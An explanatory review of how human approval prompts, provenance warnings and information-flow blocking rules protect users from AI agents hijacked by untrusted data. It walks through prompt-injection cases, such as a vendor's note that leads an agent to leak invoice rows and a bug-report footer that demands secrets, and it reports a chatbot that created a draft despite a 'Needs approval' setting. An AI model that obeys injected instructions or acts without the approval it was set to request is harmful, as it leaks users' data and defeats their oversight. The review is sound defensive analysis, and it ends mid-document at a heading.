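# Human approval of AI agent actions that depend on untrusted data: warning the approver compared with blocking the action

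## How an agent's action comes to depend on untrusted data, and what the approver is asked

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it search a mailbox, edit a file, run a command or send a message. Companies sell agents that write code, browse the web and answer correspondence. Customers give these agents access to real accounts and files, so an agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot. Many products therefore stop before a consequential step and ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse it. The approval prompt is the screen or message on which the approver decides.

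When an agent reads something a stranger could have written, such as an email or a web page, that text can change what the agent proposes to do. The approver sees only the proposal and often has no way to tell. One remedy is a provenance warning, a notice that the proposed action depends on such text. Another is a blocking rule, a fixed rule outside the model that stops the action regardless of what the approver would have decided. A third approach is to leave most decisions to automatic checks and ask people rarely. The evidence for choosing between these approaches varies in strength. It comes from experiments with people approving agent actions, older studies of people facing other security warnings, and simulations in which a program plays the approver.

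### How a stranger's text reaches the agent's decisions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that agents run. The application passes the conversation so far to the model, which produces either text for the user or a request to call a tool with arguments the model chooses. If the model requests a tool, the application makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and passes it all back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. The model itself doesn't execute anything. The surrounding program does, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls that program the harness. A single session can run to hundreds of rounds. An approval prompt appears after the model requests an action and before the harness executes it.

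Before each round, the application turns the conversation into one long string of text that contains the user's instruction and the body of every email the agent has opened. Nothing in the string reliably separates the user's instruction from text written by other people.

Untrusted data is content an agent reads that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. Costa and colleagues treat the results of a corporate database search as trusted and those of a public web search as untrusted. Prompt injection is text placed in untrusted data that leads an agent to do something its user did not ask for. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of those emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection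 from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attacker who files a public bug report with a footer made to look like a system message. The footer tells the agent to open a file of secrets and paste the contents into a public reply. A human reader would see "a normal bug report with a weird footer".

Untrusted data can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. For example, an email from a supplier might falsely state that the supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent might infer that it should propose a payment to the new account. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss this because the email contains none. Proof that the email came from the supplier's mailbox does not show that the new details are correct, since the supplier may be mistaken or someone may have broken into the mailbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that authentication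 shows where data came from but not whether it is safe or correct, so authenticated data should not be trusted automatically.

Users often want an agent's actions to depend on untrusted data, though. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if no fixed sequence of steps would complete it for all possible data. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent because the agent has to read the list before it can know what to do. If a coworker can write to that list, every action that follows depends on untrusted data, and most of those actions are fine.

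### The auditor and the invoices

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem an approver faces. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and tells it that the company's outside auditor should get "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a note from a vendor that contains injected instructions. It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

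The approver sees a request to email the auditor, as the user wanted, with the correct address and an attachment whose file name is unremarkable. The email is forbidden because of the relation between the attachment, the rows that went into it and a restriction that the user typed at the start, but the request shows neither the rows nor the restriction. Hossain and colleagues distinguish such cumulative violations from local ones, which are evident from the proposed action itself, as when an agent tries to pay a prohibited recipient. Displaying the recipient in large type helps the approver catch a local violation, but not the violation in this email.

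The approver has to know what the user allowed, what the agent is about to do, and how earlier steps connect the two. Hossain and colleagues argue that a conventional prompt shows only part of what the agent is about to do and omits the rest. The approver may well be the person who wrote "summary totals only", but that was many steps earlier, and even remembering the restriction would not tell them what is in the file.

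### Recording where data came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what it was made from. The simplest way to make it usable by a machine is a trust label, a mark on each piece of data that is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the rule by which labels pass on. If the agent makes a piece of data z from x and y, then

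label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U.

Here, the symbol ⊔ ("join") gives the less trusted of two labels, so a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

The same rule applies to what the model writes. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that persist across many requests, describes how Costa and colleagues' system keeps a running label that combines the labels of everything in the model's context. The system checks each tool call against both that label and the labels of the call's arguments.

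In the invoice example, suppose that the operator has marked the company's own ledger as trusted. The labels then go as follows.

1. The user's instruction enters the context. Label T.
2. The agent reads the invoice rows from the ledger. Label T, and the context stays at T.
3. The agent opens the vendor's note. An outsider wrote it, so its label is U, and the context drops to U.
4. The agent writes report.csv. The rows were T but the model chose what to copy after reading the note, so the file is U.
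5. The agent proposes to send report.csv to the auditor. The attachment is U and so is the decision to send it. Even the auditor's address is U if the model typed it out after step 3, because the system cannot exclude that the note supplied it.

If the agent had never opened the note, every label would have stayed at T and the send would not have raised an alarm.

The rule is deliberately crude. Hossain and colleagues' tracker also keeps the full ancestry of every input to a new file, so that no ancestor silently drops out of the record. They state explicitly that this does not assume the agent copied anything from each one. A more precise rule would have to identify which words in the context influenced the model's output, which is hard because language models process text from many sources as a single stream. The drawback of the crude rule is label creep, the spread of untrusted labels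 until most actions carry one.

This can easily happen in the example, because suppliers wrote the invoices that the ledger rows came from. An operator who takes the definition of untrusted data literally would label the rows U at step 2. The honest version of the report, which contains only totals, would then carry the same label as the forbidden one.

Trust labels can also miss the problem. Suppose there is no note and the agent copies the raw rows because it misread its instructions. Every label is T, but the email is still forbidden. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and attributed 130 of them at least partly to the model taking a wrong action and 21 to prompt injection. People post such reports because something went wrong or because they found a flaw, so the counts don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary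 use. Still, a defence that checks only for outside influence would have missed many of the reported cases.

Security engineers also label data for confidentiality. *SPA* distinguishes integrity, which concerns how far data can be trusted, from confidentiality, which concerns who may see it. Kolluri and colleagues describe confidentiality labels that list a document's permitted readers. Data made from two documents is open only to people who may read both. If the auditor is not on the list for the raw rows, a rule can stop report.csv from going to the auditor whether or not a note played any part. But totals are made from the rows too, so the same rule would stop the email the user asked for unless somebody tells the system that totals may go to people who may not see the rows. Hossain and colleagues handle this by checking the clause "summary totals only" against how the outgoing file was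 made. Their tracker reports "unknown" when its record of the file's history is incomplete.

A provenance warning can draw on either half of the record. In the example, the warning could accurately read "A vendor's note influenced this action" or "This file contains raw invoice rows." The second is far more useful to an approver who remembers the restriction.

### What a system can do with an untrusted action

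Once a proposed action carries an untrusted label, the system has five responses to choose from.

| Response | What happens to the request to send report.csv |
|---|---|
| Allow | The agent sends the file and nobody sees a prompt. |
| Ask without explanation | The approver sees the tool, the file name and the recipient, and decides. |
| Ask with a provenance warning | The approver sees the same details and a notice that the action depends on a vendor's note. |
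| Block | The rule stops the email. The agent has to find another way or give up. |
| Block with an override | The rule stops the email, and the approver may lift the block for this action. |

The third response and the last can look almost identical on screen. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can choose to turn a blocked call into an approval request that shows the tool and the label that caused the block. The user can then override the block or let it stand. Whether to call this a warning or a block is partly a matter of wording. The practical differences are how often the prompt appears and whether it presents the decision as permission for something ordinary or as an exception to a rule.

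Kolluri and colleagues add a variant in which the approver judges the data instead of the action. If a user endorses an email, the system relabels it T and the agent can act on it without further prompts. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each need a consequential action, so endorsing it replaces ten approvals with one decision. This is risky because safety then depends on a single reading of the email. A user who skimmed the vendor's note and endorsed it would have removed the label that might later have exposed the deception.

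### Two rates, and why both are needed

Comparing these responses requires some measure of how well they work. Hossain and colleagues use two:

- unsafe approval rate = forbidden proposals approved ÷ all forbidden proposals
- legitimate approval rate = harmless, wanted proposals approved ÷ all harmless, wanted proposals

The unsafe approval rate should be low and the legitimate approval rate high. Either is easy to achieve alone. Refusing every action brings the unsafe approval rate to zero but makes the agent useless, while allowing every action brings both rates to 100%.

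Between these extremes, a warning can make approvers more cautious without making them better at telling bad proposals from good ones. Suppose they review ten forbidden proposals and ten harmless ones. With the old prompt, they approve four of the forbidden and nine of the harmless. With a new warning, they approve three and eight. The unsafe approval rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the legitimate approval rate has also fallen by ten points, from 90% to 80%, so the warning may not have improved their judgment. Both rates are needed to see this.

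Both rates also apply to a blocking rule. A rule that stops every action with an untrusted label always stops the forbidden report.csv, but it also stops the honest totals if the ledger rows are labelled U. Neither rate depends on how common forbidden proposals are, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare.

### What approvers see today

Most commercial agents ask a person to approve actions, but hardly any explain where the data behind an action came from. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen pause for a person's approval while the agent runs. None of the 21 gives users trust labels, although the same search found eight academic papers proposing them. The closest equivalents were two scanning tools, mcp-scan and mcpserver-audit, which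 produce a one-time risk report for users to read before installing something. A Salesforce product labels data internally but doesn't show users the labels, so Wang and colleagues did not count it.

The prompts vary a good deal in what they show. ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus show little more than a question asking whether to allow the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows by default the raw text of the command it would run, and for file edits a comparison of the old and new versions. A few systems add a line on why the action might be risky. Devin, another coding agent, presents a plan for the user to approve as a whole. Wang and colleagues observe that the most detailed displays accompany the rarer kinds of approval, such as those for plans and file edits, and that the most common prompt is a single line containing a command.

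The approver's choices are narrow too. Some products offer only yes or no. More often the approver can also click a button such as "always allow", and each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. A few systems let the approver edit the action before it runs or send back comments.

Even people who can read a command often cannot tell from it what will happen if they approve it. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative approval prompts among the causes in 31 of their 290 reports. A prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The invoice request also lacks information the approver needs, which is in the agent's past steps rather than in a script.

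Wang and colleagues suggest that trust labels have stayed out of products because ordinary users do not think of data sources as more or less trustworthy, even when they can judge whether a single action is risky. They infer this by elimination, since even the academic designs that need the fewest resources have not been adopted, so resource demands cannot be the whole explanation. This is weak evidence, because they ran no user study and companies leave features out for many reasons. The absence of trust labels from products shows that nobody had tried them at scale by April 2026, but not whether approvers could use them.

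*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines permissions from the user's side. It reviews 21 research proposals and reports tests of five commercial agents, which the researchers set up and granted permissions in late May and early June 2026. Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat mode all relied at least part of the time on frequent approval prompts. ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Where an alternative to constant prompting existed, it was usually an automated reviewer, a model that allows or refuses actions in the user's place, and users could see little of how it decided.

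Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though its permission for drafts was set to "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the request was marked as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft is a mild case, but anyone relying on approval prompts as a safeguard has to check first that the prompts appear.

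Trust labels have since begun to appear in released software. On 20 May 2026, a few weeks after Wang and colleagues' cut-off, Microsoft added them to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, including the approval request that names the offending label. Microsoft's undated article *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, and proposes dialogs that would highlight the origin of the untrusted data. The May release falls some way short of that. A tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted, so a vendor's note that arrived through it would not trigger an approval request. One untrusted item also leaves the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it from the context. Microsoft concedes that the approval requests are coarse, and is asking developers for ideas on how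 to answer a user who asks "why was I asked to approve this?"

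## The case for telling the approver where the data came from

Someone who gives an agent a task knows what they wanted done. They do not know what the agent read along the way, or which parts of the action on the screen came from that reading. Supporters of provenance warnings want the system to supply the missing knowledge and leave the decision with the person. Their argument has five premises:

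1. Most useful work requires an agent to read untrusted data, so dependence on such data does not show that an action is harmful.
2. The user knows what they wanted.
3. The user does not know where the recipient, the amount or the file in the proposed action came from.
4. A user who learns this will decide better.
5. The person who answers for an action should be the one who decides on it.

The invoice example, in which the auditor was to get "summary totals only", puts pressure on each of these.

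### The premises and the invoices

The first premise holds in the example because the honest totals and the forbidden file both depend on supplier text, so that dependence cannot distinguish them. Filtering out malicious text beforehand would avoid the problem if filters could recognise it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares that task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The post reproduces an attack email from 2025 that looks like a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. Unlike a filter, the recipient of such an email knows whether a restructuring is under way.

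Users know what they wanted, which is also why one rule for everybody fits badly. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines. The rule frustrates a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it doesn't protect one who never wants to share passport details at all. But users don't always decide in advance what they want. Suppose the file for the auditor holds one total per supplier, and most suppliers sent a single invoice, so most of the totals are invoice amounts. Only the user can decide whether "summary totals only" permits that, and they may not have thought about it until the prompt appears. This is a reason to ask them, but the prompt has to help them form a judgement as well as apply one.

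*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a check of whether anything in the context supports each parameter of an action. In its example, the user's request mentions $30 and the agent proposes to pay $300. An approver who learns that the $300 did not come from them needs no security training to object. The check exempts parameters that the agent is supposed to make up rather than take from a source, which would include the wording of an email.

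In the invoice case, however, this kind of tracing finds nothing wrong, because the auditor is the recipient the user wanted and the request contains no amount. Tracing the file back one step shows only that the agent wrote it, but the approver needs to know what the agent made it from. So the premise holds only if the record traces the contents of files, as well as names and numbers, back through several steps.

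Hossain and colleagues tested with 80 participants whether people decide better when they know where the data came from. The answer probably depends on which fact they are given, as the two possible warnings about report.csv suggested. A vendor's note is an expected part of the job, but raw invoice rows contradict the user's restriction.

The last premise is that whoever carries the responsibility for a risk should decide whether to take it. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that some network features carry risks the industry has not fully addressed. It argues that some users may be comfortable with those risks and that users should be able to decide, especially when they work with private data. The user in the example set the restriction and would have to explain a leak, so it seems right that they should decide. But the invoice rows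 also contain the suppliers' prices, and the suppliers have no say in the decision. The approver also isn't always the one responsible. In a company, the person clicking may be a junior accountant while the firm answers for the breach. The firm can then cite the same premise to justify deciding once, by rule, for all its staff. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features an attacker could use to extract data, allows this by letting a company's administrators choose which apps and actions stay available.

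### What a good warning contains

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for cases like the invoices. They reject the usual prompt because it leaves out the evidence. They also reject a complete chronological log because, although it includes the evidence, the approver has to work out which of a dozen earlier steps matter.

Their screen follows four principles. First, it quotes the user's original restriction word for word at the top, so the approver doesn't have to rely on memory. Second, it ties the review to the exact action. A card lists the tool, the file and the recipient, using details from a recorder that logs what the agent actually does, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review. Third, a statement directly above the buttons connects the pending action to the relevant history to show the consequence. In the invoice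 case, the approver first reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then that the send would pass this file to the approved auditor. Fourth, the approver can check every claim. The screen highlights the two log entries behind the statement, lets the approver open them, and shows any gaps in the record.

A full log would contain all of these facts too. The Ledger connects the entry showing that the agent selected raw rows to the entry for the file and the request to send it, which are some way further down the log.

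The consequence statement does not mention the vendor's note, so an approver could refuse the email without learning that somebody had tried to manipulate the agent. For this decision the omission does little harm, since raw rows should not go to the auditor whatever made the agent pick them. The statement also leaves out the monitor's verdict. The monitor compares the action with the user's restriction and classifies it as allowed, a violation or unknown, but the approver sees only the description and has to draw the conclusion. Hossain and colleagues withheld the verdict for the sake of the experiment, because it would have given their screen a fact that the rival log lacked. Someone who favours informing the approver can also defend this choice on principle, but a supporter of blocking will ask why a person should decide at all when the system has already found a violation.

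A clear statement can also mislead the approver. Hossain and colleagues call the consequence summary "a new point of trust", because an approver who relies on it also relies on the monitor having traced the file correctly. They link each claim to its evidence because a confident but wrong summary could produce automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. They also propose a study that would show people deliberately false or incomplete summaries and count how many the participants catch.

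A warning is more useful if it identifies which part of the action came from untrusted data and gives the source. Most of what an agent reads is untrusted, so "this data is untrusted" leaves the approver with nothing to do except worry or click. "This recipient came from a web page, not from you" lets the approver check whether they meant this recipient. In the case of the supplier's email with false bank details, "This payment uses untrusted data" would be accurate for a genuine change of account too, but "This account number came from an email, not from your supplier records" gives the approver a reason to telephone the supplier.

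The system needs more than a trust label to write a specific warning. Under the crude labelling rule, the auditor's address can also be labelled untrusted, and a warning based only on that label would wrongly state that the address of the user's own auditor came from outside. To avoid this, the system has to compare each part of the action with the user's instruction or record each part's source separately.

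An accurate label on one part of an action can also mislead the approver about the rest. If the prompt for report.csv displayed "recipient: from you", the label would be correct, but a hurried approver might think the whole email was safe to send.

### When the description itself is untrustworthy

The main objection is that the misled agent or the untrusted page may supply the approval prompt's wording, so that a person approves one thing and the system does another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers, with no human participants. The models refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read a card built by trusted code.

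Long before AI agents, engineers faced the same problem with digital signatures, where a person might see one document on the screen while the signature covers another. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, traces the remedy to a principle known as "what you see is what you sign", which requires the display to match the content that the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices that authorise cryptocurrency payments, apply this principle on their own screens. A secure chip sends the transaction details directly to the screen, so malicious software on the computer cannot alter what the owner reads. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European payment rules similarly require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the authorisation code stop working if either changes.

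Weng turns the principle into four conditions for an agent's approval prompt. A trusted program outside the agent must write the description, based on the action itself. The description must highlight the facts that matter for security, such as data leaving for another machine or a permanent deletion. The agent must be unable to draw on, cover or answer the prompt. Only the action that the person approved may run.

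### The Verifiable Action Card

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agentic browsers, which are web browsers that an AI agent operates for the user. In one test case, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but clicking the page's "Save draft" button sends 5,000 to a stranger. If the approval prompt only repeated the button's label, the user would see the action they requested and not the payment to the stranger.

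The card has five components. In the order in which they act, they work like this:

1. Provenance fencing. As the agent reads the page, the browser wraps all the page's text in a marked block, which separates it from the instruction that the user typed. The block also warns the model that the text is data and never an instruction. Irshad and colleagues do not count on the model to heed this, since earlier work has shown that attackers can get around such markers.
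2. A ground-truth descriptor. Before any step that might be irreversible, the program that operates the browser inspects the form it is about to submit. It reads off the type of action, the destination website, the recipient, the amount and any attached file. In the example it finds a transfer, the stranger's address and the figure 5,000, whatever the button's label or the model's explanation may be.
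3. Risk gating. Fixed rules decide from the structure of the form whether the step is a commit, meaning an action with outside effects such as sending, paying, posting or deleting. The rules then compare the descriptor with the user's instruction and rate the risk as low or elevated.
4. The card. The browser displays the descriptor in its own frame, where the web page cannot write, hide or restyle anything. The card also indicates whether the details came from the user or from the page. Deny is the most prominent button, and an elevated rating adds a warning banner. A commit that matches the user's request gets a lighter prompt that takes one tap.
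5. Execution binding. The browser stores the recipient and amount that the user approved. At the moment of sending, it reads both again from the outgoing request. If either differs, it cancels the action and brings the card back.

The risk rating is a short piece of logic. For any commit,

risk is elevated if (the recipient is an outside party and the instruction does not mention it) or (there is an amount and the instruction does not mention it) or (the instruction did not ask for a commit at all).

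The last clause covers the case where a user asks for a summary of product reviews and the agent then tries to submit a form. The other two let software test whether a recipient came from a web page rather than from the user. The test is limited by its text matching, which counts a recipient as mentioned only if the address or its domain appears in the instruction. If a user writes "send it to my accountant" without typing an address, the card would flag a legitimate email.

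Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks, running 293 trials with five models. They hosted the web pages themselves and counted an attack as successful only if their server received the harmful submission, so an agent's claims about what it had done did not affect the count.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
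| No approval prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt that repeats the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card without provenance fencing | 0% | 77% |

The approver in all of these trials was a scripted program, not a person. With the ordinary prompt, the program approved the action unless the description contained one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "pay", that was absent from the user's instruction. With the card, it refused if the risk was elevated and approved if the risk was low.

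This makes the 0% less informative about approvers than it looks. The scripted approver did whatever the risk rating implied, so a rule that blocked every elevated action, with the same final check before sending, would have produced identical numbers. The experiment tested whether the software could recognise the attacks, and on these scenarios it could, without causing any legitimate task to be refused. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a property of the interface and that a study with people would be needed to establish how often anyone catches an attack. But they go too far in crediting the whole gap between 72% and 0% to the honesty of the display, because the two scripts followed different rules and only the one that used the card received a risk rating to follow.

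The paper is inconsistent about how vulnerable the agents were without a prompt. Its abstract gives a range of 68 to 100%, which covers all six models in its results: 68% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 80% each for GPT-4.1, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-32B, 83% for gpt-oss-120b and 100% for Qwen3.6-27B. The introduction gives 80 to 100% for the five models the paper calls open-weight. Gemini-2.5-Flash is one of those five, so the narrower range is correct only if that model is excluded, and Irshad and colleagues give no reason for excluding it. The wider range is the better one to use, but its upper end needs some caution because Qwen3.6-27B contributed only seven trials across all conditions. Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b supplied 248 of the 293 trials, a total that excludes a separate run of GPT-4.1.

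In the table's bottom row, attacks stayed at 0% without the fencing, but the researchers had removed only the markers around the page's text. The gate still checked whether the recipient and amount appeared in the user's instruction, which is also a form of provenance, so the result doesn't show that provenance contributes nothing.

The card would probably fail in the invoice example. The descriptor records which file a form uploads, but the risk rule doesn't cover what the file contains or what the agent made it from. If the user typed the auditor's address into the instruction, the card would rate the email as low risk and require only a single tap. If the user wrote only "our auditor", the card would flag the address as coming from outside the instruction, whether the file contained the totals or the raw rows. The card protects the approver from a false description of the action, but the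 approver also needs protection from a true description that leaves out the data's history, which is the problem the Ledger addresses.

### How much a trusted record can show

Prompts of this kind suit web forms, because a form has one field for the recipient and another for the amount. A coding agent's commands have no such fields, so Weng's prototype tries to work out what each command would do. It removes obfuscation and reads any script the command would run, which would help when the agent asks only to run setup.py. It also tracks where files came from. If the agent downloads a file and later tries to execute it, the prompt describes the step as running code from the network.

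Weng adds a fallback for commands whose effects the program cannot determine. The program marks them as uninspectable and asks the person, instead of presenting them as safe. In tests on two public collections, 10.0% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary, trusted programs passed without a prompt, and the prototype marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal usage as uninspectable. Adding programs to the trusted list would reduce the share of normal usage marked uninspectable, but more misuse would pass without a prompt. A developer who saw a warning on almost nine commands in ten would learn very little from each warning.

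The principle also depends on every consequential action passing through the checking program and on the agent being unable to tamper with the prompt. Weng's prototype assumes both without implementing them. The Verifiable Action Card at least implements its display in a working browser. Neither design guarantees that people will understand an accurate prompt. Weng compares this with a hardware wallet, which guarantees that the owner sees the real transaction but not that they understand it.

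Ordinary summarising may also drop an "unverified" mark from a provenance record before the approver sees it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that models lost the mark's meaning in 10 to 13% of summaries and in 36 to 90% of notes compressed for an agent's memory. Summaries can also add false permissions. In a held-out test in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), between 0.1% and 1.3% of the notes that two small models wrote for their own later use recorded an approval that the source record did not support. Hu recommends attaching a claim's status to it as structured data, so that the status doesn't depend on a model repeating the right words. The same reasoning supports using the Ledger's recorder, which logs events directly rather than relying on the agent's account.

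### Risk labels in products

OpenAI has put parts of this argument into its products. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) addresses the risk that a web address itself carries private information to whoever runs the site. The safeguard is, in effect, a check on where the address came from. An independent index records addresses that are already public, without access to any user's conversations. If the exact address is in the index, the agent may open it automatically. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a dialog headed "Check this link is safe", which displays the address and warns that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation.

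This is a narrower and more useful warning than "this site is untrusted". OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but judged it inadequate, partly because a trusted site can redirect to another one and partly because frequent false alarms can train people to click through. By the Ledger's standards, the dialog still leaves work for the approver, who has to inspect the address and guess which part of it might be private. OpenAI's post from March describes a stronger version of the safeguard, in which the system either shows the user the information that would leave the conversation and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Neither post explains how the system chooses between asking and blocking, or reports how users respond. OpenAI says the check guards only against leaks through the address, and that a page that passes may still contain misleading or harmful instructions.

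In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Elevated Risk labels for certain features of ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent Codex. A developer who opens the setting that gives Codex internet access sees the label, with an explanation of what will change, what risks may follow and when such access is appropriate. These labels apply to features rather than to pieces of data, so they don't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that products did not show users trust labels. In the invoice case, a label like this could have informed the user when they connected the agent to outside sources, but it would have added nothing to the prompt for report.csv.

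OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* states that the company offers the labelled features outside its standard warranties, and that users should turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risks. Prompt injection is the most common of those risks. This fits the premise that whoever is responsible for an action should decide on it, but here the user becomes responsible for the risk by turning the feature on, having learned about the feature in general and nothing about the particular action that later goes wrong.

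## The case for blocking actions that untrusted data has influenced

OpenAI uses its Elevated Risk labels to ask users to accept a risk in general, but users still have to notice a bad action when it happens. Supporters of blocking doubt that people can do this reliably and want software to block the action instead.

Suppose an approver wrongly allows one forbidden request in ten, and a hijacked agent can ask again after every refusal. If the approver's answers are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten requests. A rule produces the same result for the same action every time. The agent can't change that result by pleading or clever wording, because it depends only on the action and its labels. A rule can also use facts that the approver's screen leaves out, such as, in the invoice case, who may read the rows that went into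 report.csv.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested blocking rules with two small open models on 13 tasks, hiding an injected instruction in the material the agent had to read. Their strictest rule permitted only the actions that the user's request authorised. Under that rule, the larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of 156 attack episodes, but the attack succeeded in only 7.7%. The smaller model proposed it in 64%, and the attack succeeded in 1.3%. A written warning in the model's instructions was much less dependable. It reduced how often the larger model followed the injected instruction from 86% to 55%, and barely changed the rate for the smaller model.

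One result from the same experiment is awkward for supporters of blocking. When the researchers marked untrusted text and added a detector, no attack succeeded against the larger model, a better result than with the rule. But they used a fixed set of attacks that nobody had tuned to evade the detector. The argument for a rule is that its limits stay the same when attackers adapt.

### Labels as an ordered set

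Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, uses labels that travel with data to decide where the data may go. The labels need an order and a way to combine them. The order, written ⊑, means "no more restricted than", so T ⊑ U, where T means trusted and U means untrusted. Two labels combine into their join, which is the least restricted label that is at or above both.

T and U are the simplest case. Costa and colleagues also describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have written the data. Joining two of these takes the union of the lists, since anyone who could write either source could have shaped the result. Lists of permitted readers shrink when joined instead, and a system can use both kinds at once. Say that Ana and Ben in finance may read the ledger, and that the vendor may also read its own note:

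- ledger rows: (T, {Ana, Ben})
- vendor's note: (U, {Ana, Ben, vendor})
- file made from both: (U, {Ana, Ben})

A join can never move a label down the order, so the file stays restricted until somebody makes a deliberate exception.

The system checks the labels before every tool call. In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, a policy sets a maximum label π_f for the tool and a maximum πᵢ for each argument. The call runs only if

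ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i,

where ℓ is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call and ℓᵢ is the label of argument i. Two policies cover most cases. "Trusted action" requires that the model made the decision in a trusted context. "Permitted flow" requires that every recipient may read the data. The email with report.csv fails both, because the agent had read the vendor's note before deciding to send it and the auditor is not among the readers.

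If the labels and the policy are correct, injected text cannot make the agent take an action that the policy reserves for trusted contexts, no matter how susceptible the model is to prompt injection.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues show that the check can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. If two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, agree on everything public, and g is the combined effect of the agent's tool calls, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public. This means the calls never copy a secret into a public place. An observer can still learn secrets from which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails the auditor only when a supplier's total exceeds a limit, anyone who sees that an email went out learns that the total exceeded the limit. A stronger guarantee would prevent this, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent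 had read a secret.

### FIDES and the vendor's note

A simple agent under these rules can do very little after opening the vendor's note, because everything it decides from then on is untrusted. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which avoids this problem by hiding the note from the planner, the model that chooses the next action.

1. The agent reads the ledger. The operator has marked it as trusted, so the planner sees the rows.
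2. The agent fetches the note. The note's label is more restricted than the context's, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner needs to know whether the note disputes an invoice. It puts the question to a quarantined model, which can read the note but has no tools.
4. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no. The injected text can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction to copy the rows.
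5. The planner writes the totals and sends them.

After step 4 the context contains one untrusted bit. FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry, from yes/no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can allow actions influenced by a yes/no answer but block those influenced by free text. The published tests of FIDES left this feature out because most of the test tasks did not need it.

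The planner can also open the variable and read the note, but its context then becomes untrusted. Under the policies in those tests, the agent could then no longer create report.csv, but it could still paste the raw rows into an email. The rule for emails allowed a message if every recipient was an authorised reader, or if the agent had decided to send it while its context was trusted. If the auditor has standing permission to read the ledger, the hijacked email would go through, because "summary totals only" was an instruction for this one job and isn't recorded in any list of readers. Now suppose there is no note, the auditor has no such permission, and the model copies the rows by mistake. This email would also go through, because under the rule, a decision made in a trusted context counts as what the user intended.

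A policy that required both conditions would stop both emails, but it would also stop the honest totals whenever the auditor was missing from the list for the rows. Costa and colleagues applied this stricter policy to only one tool, which adds participants to calendar events.

The FIDES rule for payments has a similar gap. It checks whether the decision to pay is trusted but ignores the labels on the account number and the amount. If a user told the agent to pay a supplier using the details in the supplier's latest email, FIDES could pass a false account number in a variable and the check would allow the payment. Requiring a trusted account number would prevent this, but it would also block payment whenever the supplier announced a genuine change of account by email.

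### CaMeL and the fixed plan

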